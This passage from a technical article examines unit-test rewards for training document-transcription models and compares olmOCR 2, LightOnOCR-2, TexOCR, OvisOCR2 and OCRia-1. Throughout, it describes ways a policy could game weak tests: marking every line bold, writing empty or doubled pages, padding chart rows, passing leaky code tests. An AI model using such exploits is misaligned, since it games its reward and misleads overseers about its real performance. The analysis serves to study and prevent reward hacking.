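Pass-or-fail tests do not always give valid alternatives the same result. OCRia-1 failed 440 of the benchmark's tests on formulas from mathematical papers. Rangapur and colleagues found that in 143 of these failures, the output rendered to the same formula as the reference but used a form of LaTeX that the test did not accept. Counting them as passes would raise the score for that category from 85.0 to 89.9. If such a test were used as a training reward, the model would learn a particular way of writing LaTeX, as it does with edit distance.

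*ParseBench-2* (2026) also objects that a pass rate counts every test equally. On a page with 14 tests, a wrong total in a financial table removes one fourteenth of the reward, the same as a stray page number. The number of tests of each type therefore determines how much that type counts, even if nobody chose those weights deliberately.

### Why random cells are harder to exploit

If the tests always checked the first row of a table, a policy could transcribe that row correctly, make up the rest and pass every test. If the program picks cells at random, the policy cannot predict which ones will be tested. Its expected pass rate is then roughly the share of cells it places correctly, so it can raise its reward only by placing more cells correctly.

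The score for a single table is unreliable even when the tests sample cells at random. If five of a table's 100 cells are wrong and the tests check five cells, they miss every error 77 per cent of the time. But the average score over many such tables is still 95 per cent, and training depends on the average.

Poznanski and colleagues sampled the cells once, when they created the tests, so all 28 rollouts for a page faced the same tests. Since each run used each page only once, the policy could not memorise which cells the tests covered. Repeating the same pages many times would weaken this protection, unless the run sampled new cells each time. Random sampling also leaves unchecked any property of a page that no type of test covers.

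### What olmOCR 2 gained

olmOCR 2 scored 82.4 on olmOCR-bench, up from 78.5 for the previous version, with a margin of error of 1.1 points on each score. The score for tables rose from 72.9 to 84.9. Poznanski and colleagues report only the combined effect of the synthetic pages, reinforcement learning and weight averaging, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the tests.

The supervised training data also changed. The second row of the next table shows a model fine-tuned on the new data, before any reinforcement learning. The overall score also includes an eighth category, on which every model here scored about 99 or higher.

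| Model | Formulas, papers | Formulas, old scans | Tables | Old scans | Headers and footers | Several columns | Small print | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on old data | 78.6 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 43.9 | 95.1 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuned on new data | 70.8 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 45.6 | 93.7 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| olmOCR 2 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 84.9 | 47.7 | 96.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
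| Infinity-Parser | 84.4 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 47.9 | 88.7 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 82.5 |

Measured from the second row, tables improved by 7.0 points instead of 12.0, because the new data alone had already added 5.0. Formulas in papers improved by 12.2 points instead of 4.4, because the new data had lowered their score. In their later account, Poznanski and colleagues attribute 5.3 points overall to reinforcement learning, mostly from formulas and tables. Reinforcement learning added little on old scans of ordinary text, which they take as a sign that heavily degraded text is mainly a recognition problem. The synthetic pages are also clean browser renderings, so the model gets little practice with faded type.

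Ai2 notes that training and the benchmark use the same testing framework on separate pages. The benchmark therefore shows that the model learned to pass such tests on new pages, but a weakness in one type of test would affect both the training reward and the benchmark score. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* gives scores on a separate benchmark, PureDocBench, of 63.8 for olmOCR 2 and 55.9 for the original olmOCR. That difference may reflect any of the changes between the two versions, including a newer base model.

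Infinity-Parser, trained with a reward based on edit distance, did about as well as olmOCR 2 on tables and formulas, where pass-or-fail tests should help most. It was clearly behind only on headers and footers, which the benchmark wants models to leave out. Without that category, Infinity-Parser would average 81.6 and olmOCR 2 would average 80.5.

These figures do not show which reward is better, because olmOCR 2 had a long supervised stage and Infinity-Parser had none. Infinity-Parser's score comes from its developers, Wang and colleagues, and small differences in setup can change results on this benchmark. When Rangapur and colleagues ran six systems themselves, they got scores 1.8 to 5.7 points below the published ones. They warn that page-image resolution alone can account for 2 to 3 points.

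A fair comparison would require training the same model on the same pages twice, once with edit distance as the reward and once with unit tests. Poznanski and colleagues left that comparison to future work, and their 2026 paper does not include it. Wang and colleagues came closest in *DocPO*, where they compared edit distance with graded scores for structure on one model, but they did not include a run with unit tests. The case for unit tests over edit distance as a training reward therefore still depends on the examples and the derivation above.

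### LightOnOCR-2: more tests, and one reversed

Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, applied the olmOCR 2 recipe to LightOnOCR-2, a one-billion-parameter model. They added a penalty for repetitive output, which they detected by how well the text compresses. They also added checks for formulas that fail to render and for untidy markup, such as unbalanced delimiters. They dropped the reward for information about the page.

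LightOnOCR-2's training reverses one type of olmOCR test. The original tests reward a model for leaving out headers, footers and page numbers, so an empty output would get a perfect score on them. LightOnOCR-2 is supposed to transcribe everything on the page, so its training rewards including that text. Each version enforces a particular convention about what to transcribe, and neither is wrong.

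Their results separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised data. The first six rows of the next table come from olmOCR-bench, whose original header tests still reward omission, and the last two come from OmniDocBench. The last column shows a model whose weights are 40 per cent of the way from the original model's weights to those after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Before | After | Merged |
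|---|---|---|---|
| Average without headers and footers | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Formulas, papers | 84.9 | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| Formulas, old scans | 80.3 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Tables | 86.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Old scans | 47.0 | 42.2 | 45.4 |
| Headers and footers | 31.1 | 19.7 | 25.1 |
| English text, edit distance (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| English tables, TEDS | 82.9 | 85.7 | 84.3 |

Results on formulas and tables improved, as in olmOCR 2. The share of outputs stuck in a repetitive loop fell from 1.14 to 0.50 per cent. The drop on headers and footers is expected, given the reversed tests.

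The declines on old scans and English text are harder to interpret. The reversed tests may explain part of them, because some of the tests on old scans also check that text is absent, and extra headers would increase the edit distance wherever the reference omits them. Taghadouini and colleagues treat OmniDocBench as secondary evidence because its edit distances depend on formatting conventions. But when they trained their previous model with the same recipe, its average on olmOCR-bench rose from 76.1 to 77.7 while its edit distance on English text nearly tripled, from 0.090 to 0.267. A change that large could include real misreadings, which only a comparison of the outputs could rule out.

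### TexOCR: removing one group of tests at a time

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TEXOCR*, trained a two-billion-parameter model to turn pages of scientific papers into LaTeX code that compiles. They converted nine measures into pass-or-fail tests, setting a threshold for those that give graded scores, such as edit distance.

Applying a threshold to a score makes the result binary but keeps the score's flaws. With a threshold of 0.90, a valid caption placement that scored 0.88 would fail, and a page with a wrong digit that scored 0.9995 would pass.

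The tests fall into three groups. Structure tests check section titles, citations and references to figures and tables. Usability tests check whether the page compiles, whether the output is badly malformed, and how similar it is to the reference overall. Transcription tests check sentences, formulas and the numbers in tables. Wang and colleagues trained the model with all the tests, then repeated the training three times, leaving out a different group each time.

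| Tests in the reward | Structure | Usability | Transcription | Overall | Documents that compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 44.3% |
| All | 83.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 45.2% |
| No structure tests | 73.1 | 67.2 | 70.6 | 70.3 | 46.4% |
| No usability tests | 75.1 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 46.3% |
| No transcription tests | 77.4 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 48.9% |

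Each group's score is lowest when training leaves out that group's tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that each test improves the specific ability it checks. The table supports this only in part, because removing any group also lowers the other two scores. Without the usability tests, for example, the structure score loses 8.0 of the 9.1 points it had gained, although all the structure tests are still in the reward. One possible reason is that rollouts tie more often when there are fewer tests to separate them.

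The compilation test seems to have had almost no effect on compilation. With all the tests, the share of documents that compile rose by only 0.9 points, and the run without the usability tests had a slightly higher share. The training test compiles a single page in a minimal document, whereas the benchmark compiles all the pages of a paper together, so a page can pass the test and still break the full document. Before any of this training, 57.4 per cent of the model's documents compiled. The untrained model also wrote few correct citations or references, and simpler code is less likely to fail.

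### OvisOCR2: graded scores with pass-or-fail guards

*OvisOCR2 Technical Report* describes a reward that scores text by edit similarity, formulas by CDM and tables by TEDS, then averages whichever of these graded scores apply to the page. If a page contains text and one table, the table counts for half the reward, however short it is. A wrong cell therefore lowers the reward more than it would if the whole page were scored as one string.

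Pass-or-fail checks then set the affected scores to zero if the output reaches the length limit before it is finished or contains a structure that a program cannot parse. A table with a small mistake still earns partial credit if a program can parse it.

The developers used this reward to train a four-billion-parameter model, then trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the smaller model, it drifted further from its starting point and its table scores declined. The final model scored 96.58 on OmniDocBench, but that benchmark averages the same three measures as the reward. The report does not compare results with and without the guards, so their contribution is unknown.

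### When every rollout fails

The main objection to pass-or-fail tests is still that they give no partial credit, and Wang and colleagues call the olmOCR 2 reward sparse for this reason in *DocPO*. Testing a sample of cells from each table weakens the objection. If 90 of 100 cells are right, the table passes about 90 per cent of its cell tests, while a missing table passes none. The objection applies fully when a table has only one test, because a nearly correct table that fails it gets no more reward than a missing one. It also applies to formulas, because one wrong symbol makes the whole formula fail.

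If every rollout for a page fails the same test, that test doesn't affect which rollouts the update favours. The policy can still learn from the page's other tests, but it learns nothing about the formula or cell it always gets wrong.

A group of rollouts is more likely to include a pass if the test is easier or the group is larger. Suppose the policy gets each symbol of a formula right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then transcribes a 20-symbol formula perfectly in 12 per cent of rollouts. A group of 28 rollouts includes at least one perfect transcription 97 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a group of eight. For a 60-symbol formula, even a group of 28 includes one only 5 per cent of the time. Edit similarity would still distinguish a rollout with four wrong symbols from one with seven.

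Large groups therefore suit this kind of reward. Both olmOCR 2 and LightOnOCR-2 used 28 rollouts per page, and Wang and colleagues found for TexOCR that larger groups, up to 24, gave steadier results. Supervised training before reinforcement learning also helps. olmOCR 2's reinforcement learning started from a model that already scored 78.3 on the benchmark and so could pass most kinds of test at least some of the time.

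Another remedy is to choose pages on which the rollouts' scores differ. OvisOCR2 ran the current policy on candidate pages and dropped those that were very easy, extremely hard or scored alike in every attempt. Its reward was graded, so partial credit had not removed the problem of uniform scores.

Rangapur and colleagues also found many such pages with their mostly graded reward. They transcribed each candidate page eight times with the fine-tuned model, and the attempts agreed on 6,096 pages. The model already transcribed 4,713 of these correctly and consistently did badly on 1,215. The reference looked unreliable for the other 168. A run trained without pages on which the attempts agreed was ahead both times they measured it, but its lead over the run with those pages was shrinking, and the two had improved at different things. The researchers trained OCRia-1 on the full set, which included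 3,473 pages on which the attempts agreed.

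## What pass-or-fail tests still let through

Some developers believe rule-based checks prevent reward hacking. In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to answer questions about images using tools such as a depth estimator. A program compared each final answer with the known correct answer. The researchers write that this avoids neural reward models, "thereby preventing reward hacking".

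A fixed program has no learned weights, so a policy cannot exploit it by finding unusual outputs that a learned judge would score wrongly. But the policy can still gain from anything the program does not check. Zhou and colleagues turned their training data into multiple-choice questions and set the reward to 1 if the format and the answer were both right, and −1 otherwise. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a group of eight blind guesses includes at least one right answer 90 per cent of the time. GRPO reinforces a correct guess as strongly as a correct answer based on the image.

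Lucky guesses push the policy in different directions and mostly cancel out if the right answers follow no pattern. But if the wording of a question hints at its answer, their effects add up, and the policy can get more reward without using the image. Zhou and colleagues dropped questions that were too easy for a seven-billion-parameter model, which probably removed some questions with such hints.

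### Tests that check only one direction

Suppose a page has 20 lines, four of them in bold, and the tests check only that the transcription marks those four as bold. A policy that marks three of the four scores 0.75, while one that marks all 20 lines scores 1. These tests measure only recall because they detect missing marks but not false ones. Rangapur and colleagues describe the formatting tests behind their reward the same way, and they added a penalty for excess styling.

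The usual remedy is to test the opposite as well. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench*, present a benchmark of about 2,000 pages from business and government documents. Some of its tests require that a phrase is bold, and others require that a phrase is not. If p is the share of positive tests passed and n the share of negative tests passed, the styling score is

S = (1 + β²) p n / (β² p + n), with β = 0.5.

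The table applies both methods to the 20-line page, with one test per line.

| Output | p | n | Positive tests only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the four bold lines marked | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| All four marked, plus four plain lines | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Every line marked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing marked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Marking every line no longer works, but marking four plain lines to catch one more bold line still raises the score. Zhang and colleagues say they chose β to penalise false styling more than missed styling, but the formula as printed does the opposite, so a policy trained on it would learn to mark doubtful lines. If p and n were swapped in the denominator, the first two scores would be 0.94 and 0.79, and the extra marks would lower the score.

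Tests that check that text is absent have the opposite weakness, because an empty page passes them all. *dots.ocr* (2025) reports that GOT-OCR, an older transcription model, passed only 0.2 per cent of the table tests on olmOCR-bench but 93.6 per cent of the tests that headers and footers are absent. An early version of olmOCR passed about as many of the header and footer tests, but it also passed 71 per cent of the table tests. A high score on absence tests can therefore be weak evidence of accurate transcription. A policy in training could earn the same credit by writing less, though these results do not show that GOT-OCR exploited the tests.

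A policy can also pass a test of reading order by repeating text. Each order test in ParseBench compares two passages and passes if the first occurrence of the earlier one comes before the last occurrence of the later one. Zhang and colleagues chose this lenient rule so that a heading repeated in a table of contents would not cause a failure. But a policy that wrote the whole page twice would pass every order test, however badly it had shuffled the text, because the first occurrence of the earlier passage would be in the first copy and the last occurrence of the later passage would be in the second. ParseBench's separate tests for duplicated text would catch this, but a reward that used only the order tests would miss it.

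The chart tests in ParseBench are one-sided too. Each test specifies a value and its labels, and passes if the value appears under those labels in the model's table. If the chart prints no numbers, the value may be off by 1 per cent. The rule, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, does not penalise extra rows. A policy that could tell only that the bar for March lies between 40 and 50 could therefore write about a dozen rows for March, spaced 2 per cent apart, and one of them would pass. The same incentive led VLM-R1 to draw too many boxes, although here it is only inferred from the rule.

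### What a sample of tests misses

Suppose a table has 200 cells, 10 of them wrong, and the tests check five cells chosen at random. The probability that all five are right is

(190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) × (187/197) × (186/196) ≈ 0.77.

The table therefore gets full marks 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the 100-cell table with five errors described earlier. The tests would have to cover about 51 cells to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 10 errors.

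Training compares rollouts, so it matters more how often the tests rank two tables correctly. Suppose a second rollout has only two wrong cells, placed independently of the first rollout's errors. Both tables pass all five tests 73 per cent of the time, and the difference between them then has no effect on the update. In 22 per cent of cases only the better table passes them all, and in 4 per cent only the worse one does, so the signal favours the better table on average.

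Tests can check an even smaller share of a chart. Zhang and colleagues check at most 10 points per chart, and one of their examples of a dense chart has 10 lines over 20 months, or 200 points.

A policy can exploit gaps in the tests only if they follow a pattern. LlamaIndex's *OlmOCR-Bench Review* criticises several such gaps in olmOCR-bench. The benchmark's order tests avoid captions, footnotes and floating elements, and its table tests come only from tables that Google's Gemini Flash could parse consistently. A reward with the same gaps would never penalise a misplaced footnote, so a policy could neglect footnote placement on every page without having to guess where the tests are.

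LlamaIndex also points out that a model can drop whole paragraphs and still pass if its output includes the one phrase being tested. As with table cells, a policy gains from this only if it can predict what the tests will check.

Other tests cover the whole page but check a property that wrong outputs can also have. ParseBench compares how often each digit appears in the output and in the reference, which catches a 6 misread as an 8. It misses any rearrangement of the digits on the page, including the exchange of two equally frequent digits, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it would miss "Rent 1,250" misread as "Rent 2,150", or the totals of two invoices being swapped. A test on whole words would catch the first error, but only a test that links each total to its invoice would catch the second.

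### Trading easy tests for hard ones

The share of tests passed is a graded score, so a policy can raise it by passing more tests of one kind while failing more of another. Suppose a page has 10 tests on its running text and four on its table. A change that passes two more text tests and one fewer table test raises the reward by 1/14, even if someone wanted the page for its table. This trade can result from a habit that helps with one kind of test and hurts with the other, such as ending long tables early so that the text after them fits within the length limit.

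Weighting tests changes how large a gain on one kind must be to offset a loss on another, but such offsets remain possible. ParseBench first averages the tests of each type, so that hundreds of sentence tests on a page do not outweigh its other tests. For running text, it then gives correct wording twice the weight of reading order. If a page has both kinds of test, a gain of 20 percentage points on order offsets a loss of 10 on wording.

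Joining tests with "and", so that a policy is rewarded only if it passes all of them, prevents it from trading a failure on one for a pass on another. In ParseBench's test of locating elements on a page, an element passes only if its region, label and text are all right. Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging the three would give too much credit to partial successes. Applying the same rule to a whole page would prevent every such trade on it, but would make the reward much sparser. If a policy passes each of 14 tests 90 per cent of the time, independently, 23 per cent of its rollouts pass them all. At 70 per cent per test, fewer than 1 per cent do, and 83 per cent of groups of 28 rollouts contain no complete success. Joining only the tests that belong together, such as those for a number and its column header, reduces this sparsity.

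### Invented text and faulty tests

Edit distance can reward a policy for guessing words that it cannot read, as in the illegible text example above. A test for an exact phrase largely removes that incentive, because a half-right guess fails just as an omission does. But a guess is sometimes fully right and passes, so a policy will learn to leave a gap only if something else in the reward penalises invented text.

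A bug removed every blank page from the training data for Ai2's olmOCR, and the model made up text when given a blank page. Ai2's own benchmark, olmOCR-bench, did not detect this, and the model's overall score stayed at 78.5 after the developers fixed the bug and retrained it. ParseBench does include tests for sentences that do not belong on the page.

The answer a test expects can also be wrong. Rigal, Dupriez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion*, examined 59 cases in which strong models had failed an olmOCR-bench test. They attributed more than half of these failures to errors or ambiguities in the test, not to the transcription. The share of faulty tests in the whole benchmark is smaller, because strong models pass most of the sound tests and faulty ones are therefore overrepresented among the failures. If a model fails 15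 per cent of the tests and half of those failures come from faulty tests, about 7.5 per cent of the tests are faulty.

A faulty test affects training only if some rollout passes it by making the same mistake as the reference. GRPO then reinforces that mistake. As a model improves, a larger share of the reward it can still gain comes from faulty tests.

olmOCR 2 avoids most wrong references by training on synthetic pages whose text is known, but this opens another route. The policy can get better at the kind of page the generator produces without improving as much on real ones. LlamaIndex adds that a Claude model also generated the HTML behind some of the order tests in olmOCR-bench, and argues that a model trained on Claude's pages could therefore have an advantage there. It gives no measurement of the size of that advantage.

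Results on another team's benchmark of difficult French pages provide little evidence about the effect of synthetic pages, because one model's score differed by almost 11 points between two runs. Rigal and colleagues built the benchmark with the same style of test as olmOCR-bench. In their run, olmOCR 2 passed 46.1 per cent of the tests and dots.ocr passed 54.7 per cent, even though dots.ocr scores about three points lower than olmOCR 2 on olmOCR-bench. But olmOCR 2 was built mainly for English, and it reached 56.9 per cent when Rangapur and colleagues ran it on the French benchmark with their own settings.

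### Properties that no test covers

Rangapur and colleagues report that olmOCR 2 scores 0.73 for tables and 0.84 for text content on ParseBench, but only 0.14 for charts and 0.02 for text formatting. They list these figures alongside a score of 83.1 on olmOCR-bench, which averages the three categories for tables and formulas. They give the official score over all eight categories as 82.3.

The evidence suggests that the contrast comes from the tests' narrow scope rather than from reward hacking. Neither olmOCR-bench nor the tests that olmOCR 2 trained on cover charts or formatting, so the model got no reward for turning charts into data. Its score rose on formulas and tables because it transcribed them better. *Falcon Perception* (2026), which presents another transcription model, describes olmOCR-bench as a strict test of factual correctness that does not measure the quality of the full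 output.

Some systems not trained on olmOCR's tests have similar gaps. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Microsoft's commercial document service scored 1.6 per cent on charts, and Amazon's scored 6.0 per cent on charts and 3.7 per cent on formatting. LightOnOCR-2 was trained on tests like olmOCR's, and it scored 0.15 on charts but 0.64 on formatting. Using unit tests as a reward therefore does not by itself make a model lose formatting. What the model learned to write during supervised training probably matters more.

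Reinforcement learning could still have made the formatting worse. The KL penalty is the only part of the reward that protects a property no test covers, and its coefficient was only 0.01 for olmOCR 2. If leaving out bold marks made phrases easier to match or outputs easier to finish, training would favour leaving them out. Scoring the model on ParseBench before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the formatting got worse, but the published figures cover only the finished model.

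These numbers come from ParseBench, which was made by LlamaIndex. The company sells a transcription service called LlamaParse, which ranks first on ParseBench with 84.9 per cent. It also developed OCRia-1, so the same firm chose what to measure and ran a competitor's model. That is a good reason to distrust the overall ranking, since including charts and formatting as two of the dimensions favours systems built for them. olmOCR 2's poor results on both are easier to trust, because the pages and the scoring program are public and small differences in setup are unlikely to explain scores this close to zero.

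### One set of rules for training and evaluation

olmOCR 2's training and its benchmark apply the same rules to different pages. If a rule accepts a type of wrong output, training makes that output more common and the benchmark counts it as correct, so the training reward and the benchmark score both rise as if the model had improved. For the same reason, AffectGPT-R1 kept a high test score when it produced long lists of emotion words.

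For most of the reward terms that score content, the OCRia-1 report lists the benchmark rule that the term mirrors. One term for tables is ParseBench's table metric, and a penalty on charts calls ParseBench's scoring code directly. Another term is the pass rate on tests in the style of olmOCR-bench.

If the shared rules inflated the results, OCRia-1 should do best where the rules overlap. The table below compares its lead over the next-best system on several measures.

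| Measure | OCRia-1 | Next best | Does the reward mirror the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParseBench, charts | 0.85 | 0.66 | yes |
| ParseBench, formatting | 0.83 | 0.68 | yes |
| ParseBench, tables | 0.92 | 0.89 | yes |
| PulseBench-Tab, tables | 0.84 | 0.82 | no |
| French pages, text in graphics | 78.5% | 72.8% | only in style |

The two largest leads are in areas with shared rules, but the developers also concentrated their training data on those areas. On tables, the lead is about the same whether or not the rule is shared. The French tests check only that words printed in a figure appear in the output, so they cannot confirm that OCRia-1 matches numbers to the right labels. Inflated scores and real specialisation would explain these results equally well. A chart benchmark from another organisation, with different rules, could distinguish between them.

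Using the same rules for training and benchmarking saves effort, because the scoring code already exists and, if a test captures what users need, training on anything else is wasteful. But the benchmark then no longer provides independent evidence about the tests.

### An experiment with leaky code tests

The best causal evidence on how weak tests affect training comes from programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used MBPP, a public collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Some wrong programs pass the original tests but fail the added ones, so a policy trained on the original tests is rewarded for writing those programs. These reward errors repeat, unlike random noise, because the same wrong program passes every time.

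Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters twice on the same 250 tasks, once with the original, leaky tests as the reward and once with the additional ones. Everything else was the same, and each version ran for 400 steps with each of five random seeds. Zhang then evaluated both versions on 292 other tasks with the larger set of tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and thresholds before collecting the data.

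| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training reward with the leaky tests | 8.37 points |
| Rewarded programs that failed the additional tests, on tasks known to leak | 45.9% |
| The same, on other tasks | 2.1% |
| Share of 2,821 such programs that were truly wrong | 47.57% |
| Advantage of the stronger tests on held-out tasks | 0.20 points |

The leaky tests rewarded many wrong programs and inflated the training score, but the resulting models were almost as good as those trained with the stronger tests. With 95 per cent confidence, the stronger tests improved held-out performance by at most 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

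The 47.57 per cent figure is exploratory, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 per cent. It was initially 68.84 per cent and fell as Zhang found more cases where the additional tests were wrong, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs the task did not allow. For two other small models, the figures were 45 and 63 per cent.

According to Zhang, so much misplaced reward did so little harm because training selected errors that the model was already making and did not teach it new ones. The share of false positives among rewarded programs rose only from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent during training. Untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, and 16 attempts per task before training predicted which tasks would leak, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

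This is partly because GRPO compares programs within a group. If a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, they get the same advantage, so the update does not favour the wrong one. For an update to reinforce only wrong code, every passing program in the group must be wrong, which happened in 11.9 per cent of the groups with at least one pass.

The result covers small models, short tasks and fairly brief training. Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps for the two other models and again found no growth in false positives, although a moderate rise in one of them could easily have gone undetected. The average may also hide harm on particular tasks. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the first model did 1.60 points better when trained on the stronger tests, but the second did 1.39 points worse, so there is no consistent effect.

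### From programs to pages

Some of this should also apply to page transcription. Weak tests will reward wrong transcriptions, and the training reward will overstate the improvement, whether or not the model gets worse. Zhang's audit also suggests caution in rescoring transcriptions with stricter tests, since part of the apparent error may come from those tests.

The reassuring part is less certain to carry over to pages. Running a program on one input exercises much of its code, so even a few tests have a good chance of exposing a serious bug. A test on one table cell checks only that cell, so errors in the untested parts of a page can accumulate without affecting any test result.

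Errors on pages also repeat more easily than errors in programs. On the task whose tests let the most errors through, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined were all different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. But marking every line in bold or leaving out every footnote can pass on many pages, and the policy needs to discover it only once. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker was deliberately made to accept any answer containing a particular word, and accuracy collapsed. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false positives caused anything from a plateau to a collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors rather than how common they were.

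## Testing and repairing a reward before training

Developers can find many of these exploits without training a model, because the scoring program can also score outputs written by a person. They write bad outputs that a policy could learn to produce without reading any better, then compare their scores with the score of a correct but incomplete answer, such as an accurate transcription of half the page. If a bad output scores higher, training may move the policy toward it, so developers should repair the reward before training.

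### Seven outputs for one page

An example page has 2,000 characters in five paragraphs of equal length, and ten tests. Eight presence tests check for phrases spread evenly over the page. One order test checks that a passage in the second paragraph comes before one in the fourth, and fails if either passage is missing. One absence test checks that the page number does not appear. The last column of the table includes two repairs, described below.

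| Output | Edit similarity | Share of tests passed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct page | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One wrong digit | 0.9995 | 0.9 or 1.0 | 0.9 or 1.0 |
| Page written twice | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Paragraphs in reverse order | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First half of the page | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First line and page number only | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The page written twice passes every test. Its edit similarity is 0.50, the same as for a correct half page, because half of its 4,000 characters are surplus. Adding an eleventh test for repetition would hardly help, because the doubled page would still pass 10 of 11 tests and score 0.91, while the half page would pass 6 and score 0.55. The repetition check has to apply to the whole score, for example by setting the score to zero if a paragraph appears more often in the output than on the page.

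The empty page passes the absence test, so it scores higher than an output with the first line and the page number. This reward therefore scores writing nothing higher than an honest attempt when the policy can barely read the page. Counting the absence test only if the output passes at least one presence test fixes this. Real benchmarks have the same flaw. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit that found that τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks.

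Edit similarity ranks the page with reversed paragraphs below the half page, but the tests rank it far above. The tests' ranking is right for a search index but wrong if someone has to read the text. Giving the order test more weight would not change that ranking, because the half page fails the order test too. Several order tests, each comparing neighbouring paragraphs, would distinguish the two outputs, because the half page would pass some of them and the reversed page would pass none.

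Under the tests, the wrong digit lowers the reward by 0.1 if a tested phrase contains it, and otherwise has no effect. Neither repair changes this, and only adding more tests on numbers would.

### Adding correct outputs to the list

A repair can also make a reward too strict. The repetition check above would wrongly give zero to a correct page if the reference had merged two identical paragraphs. The list should therefore include correct outputs that differ from the reference, such as a caption in another valid position, a formula in different LaTeX or a table with different bold markup.

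*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, builds a list of answers with known verdicts by altering correct answers. Some changes keep an answer valid and others make it invalid. When an early version of the benchmark's scoring program was used as a reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

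*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested reward programs for arithmetic, short programs and structured commands. One deliberately faulty arithmetic checker, which took the first number in a response as the answer, accepted 83 per cent of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23 per cent. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance then brought the rate to zero. Adding checks one at a time shows which ones are worth keeping.

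In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search using only the rewards took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the faulty arithmetic checker accepted. Ray planted the bugs and designed the fixes, so these rates are not estimates of how often real checkers fail.

Ray also ran an existing checker for structured commands on 80 wrong commands. The checker accepted none, but it had failed to parse any of them. The set contained no correct commands, and a reward that rejects everything will pass any test made up only of bad answers, so the result didn't show whether the checker could tell correct commands from wrong ones.

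### Three rules from OCRia-1

Rangapur and colleagues tested every one of OCRia-1's thirty-four reward terms on constructed answers before training. They drew three rules from the failures:

- **A term with nothing to compare must return zero.** Some terms had returned a fixed middle score in this case, and an empty answer received a quarter of the summed score. That would happen, for example, if terms with half the total weight each returned 0.5.
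- **A check on order must require content.** An empty sequence is never out of order, so an empty answer scored well on reading order.
- **A check on counts or labels must require correct placement.** Otherwise an answer with the right number of elements, all in the wrong places, still scores well.

The first rule does not penalise pages that lack an element. If a page has no table and every rollout scores zero on the table term, GRPO subtracts the same average from all of them, so the term has no effect.

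The second rule would have helped with Infinity-Parser's reward, whose order term gives the maximum score of 1 to a transcription of only the heading. On a page with ten paragraphs, multiplying that term by the share of paragraphs present would reduce it to 0.1.

OCRia-1's reward terms for charts follow the third rule. One term measures the share of data values that have the right row and column headers, and another penalizes output that gives the chart's numbers without usable labels. On pages with a table or chart, a further penalty treats an empty HTML table the same as a missing one, so the model gains nothing by writing an empty table.

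Rangapur and colleagues publish the rules but not the constructed answers or their scores. They tested the terms separately, but some failures appear only when terms are combined. Developers can check for these failures by putting constructed answers and ordinary rollouts in one group and computing the advantages that training would use.

### A gate on length

A policy can earn more from some of OCRia-1's terms by writing more text, so the reward multiplies seven content scores by a factor that depends on length. For long outputs the factor is

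g = (4 − ρ) / 2.5, with ρ = n / (n* + 167)

where n is the number of characters in the output and n* the number in the reference. The factor is 1 if ρ is at most 1.5 and zero if ρ is 4 or more. For an output of 5,000 characters and a reference of 2,000, ρ is 5,000/2,167, or 2.31, and g is 0.68. The output keeps 68 per cent of the credit for its content.

The added 167 characters protect short pages. If the reference has 100 characters and the output has 250, the plain ratio is 2.5, but ρ is only 0.94, so the output keeps all its credit.

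A second factor reduces the credit for very short outputs, and a third reduces it for runaway repetition. A separate penalty applies to long outputs. The next table shows the two length factors combined and the penalty before weighting, for a reference of 2,000 characters and an output without runaway repetition.

| Characters in the output | Credit kept | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
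| 500 | 61% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 86% | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 68% | 1 |
| 8,700 | 0% | 1 |

With the gate alone, a page written twice (4,000 characters) would keep 86 per cent of its credit. The length penalty lowers the credit more than the gate does, and OCRia-1's reward also has a penalty for writing the same content twice.

### Penalties that a policy can dodge

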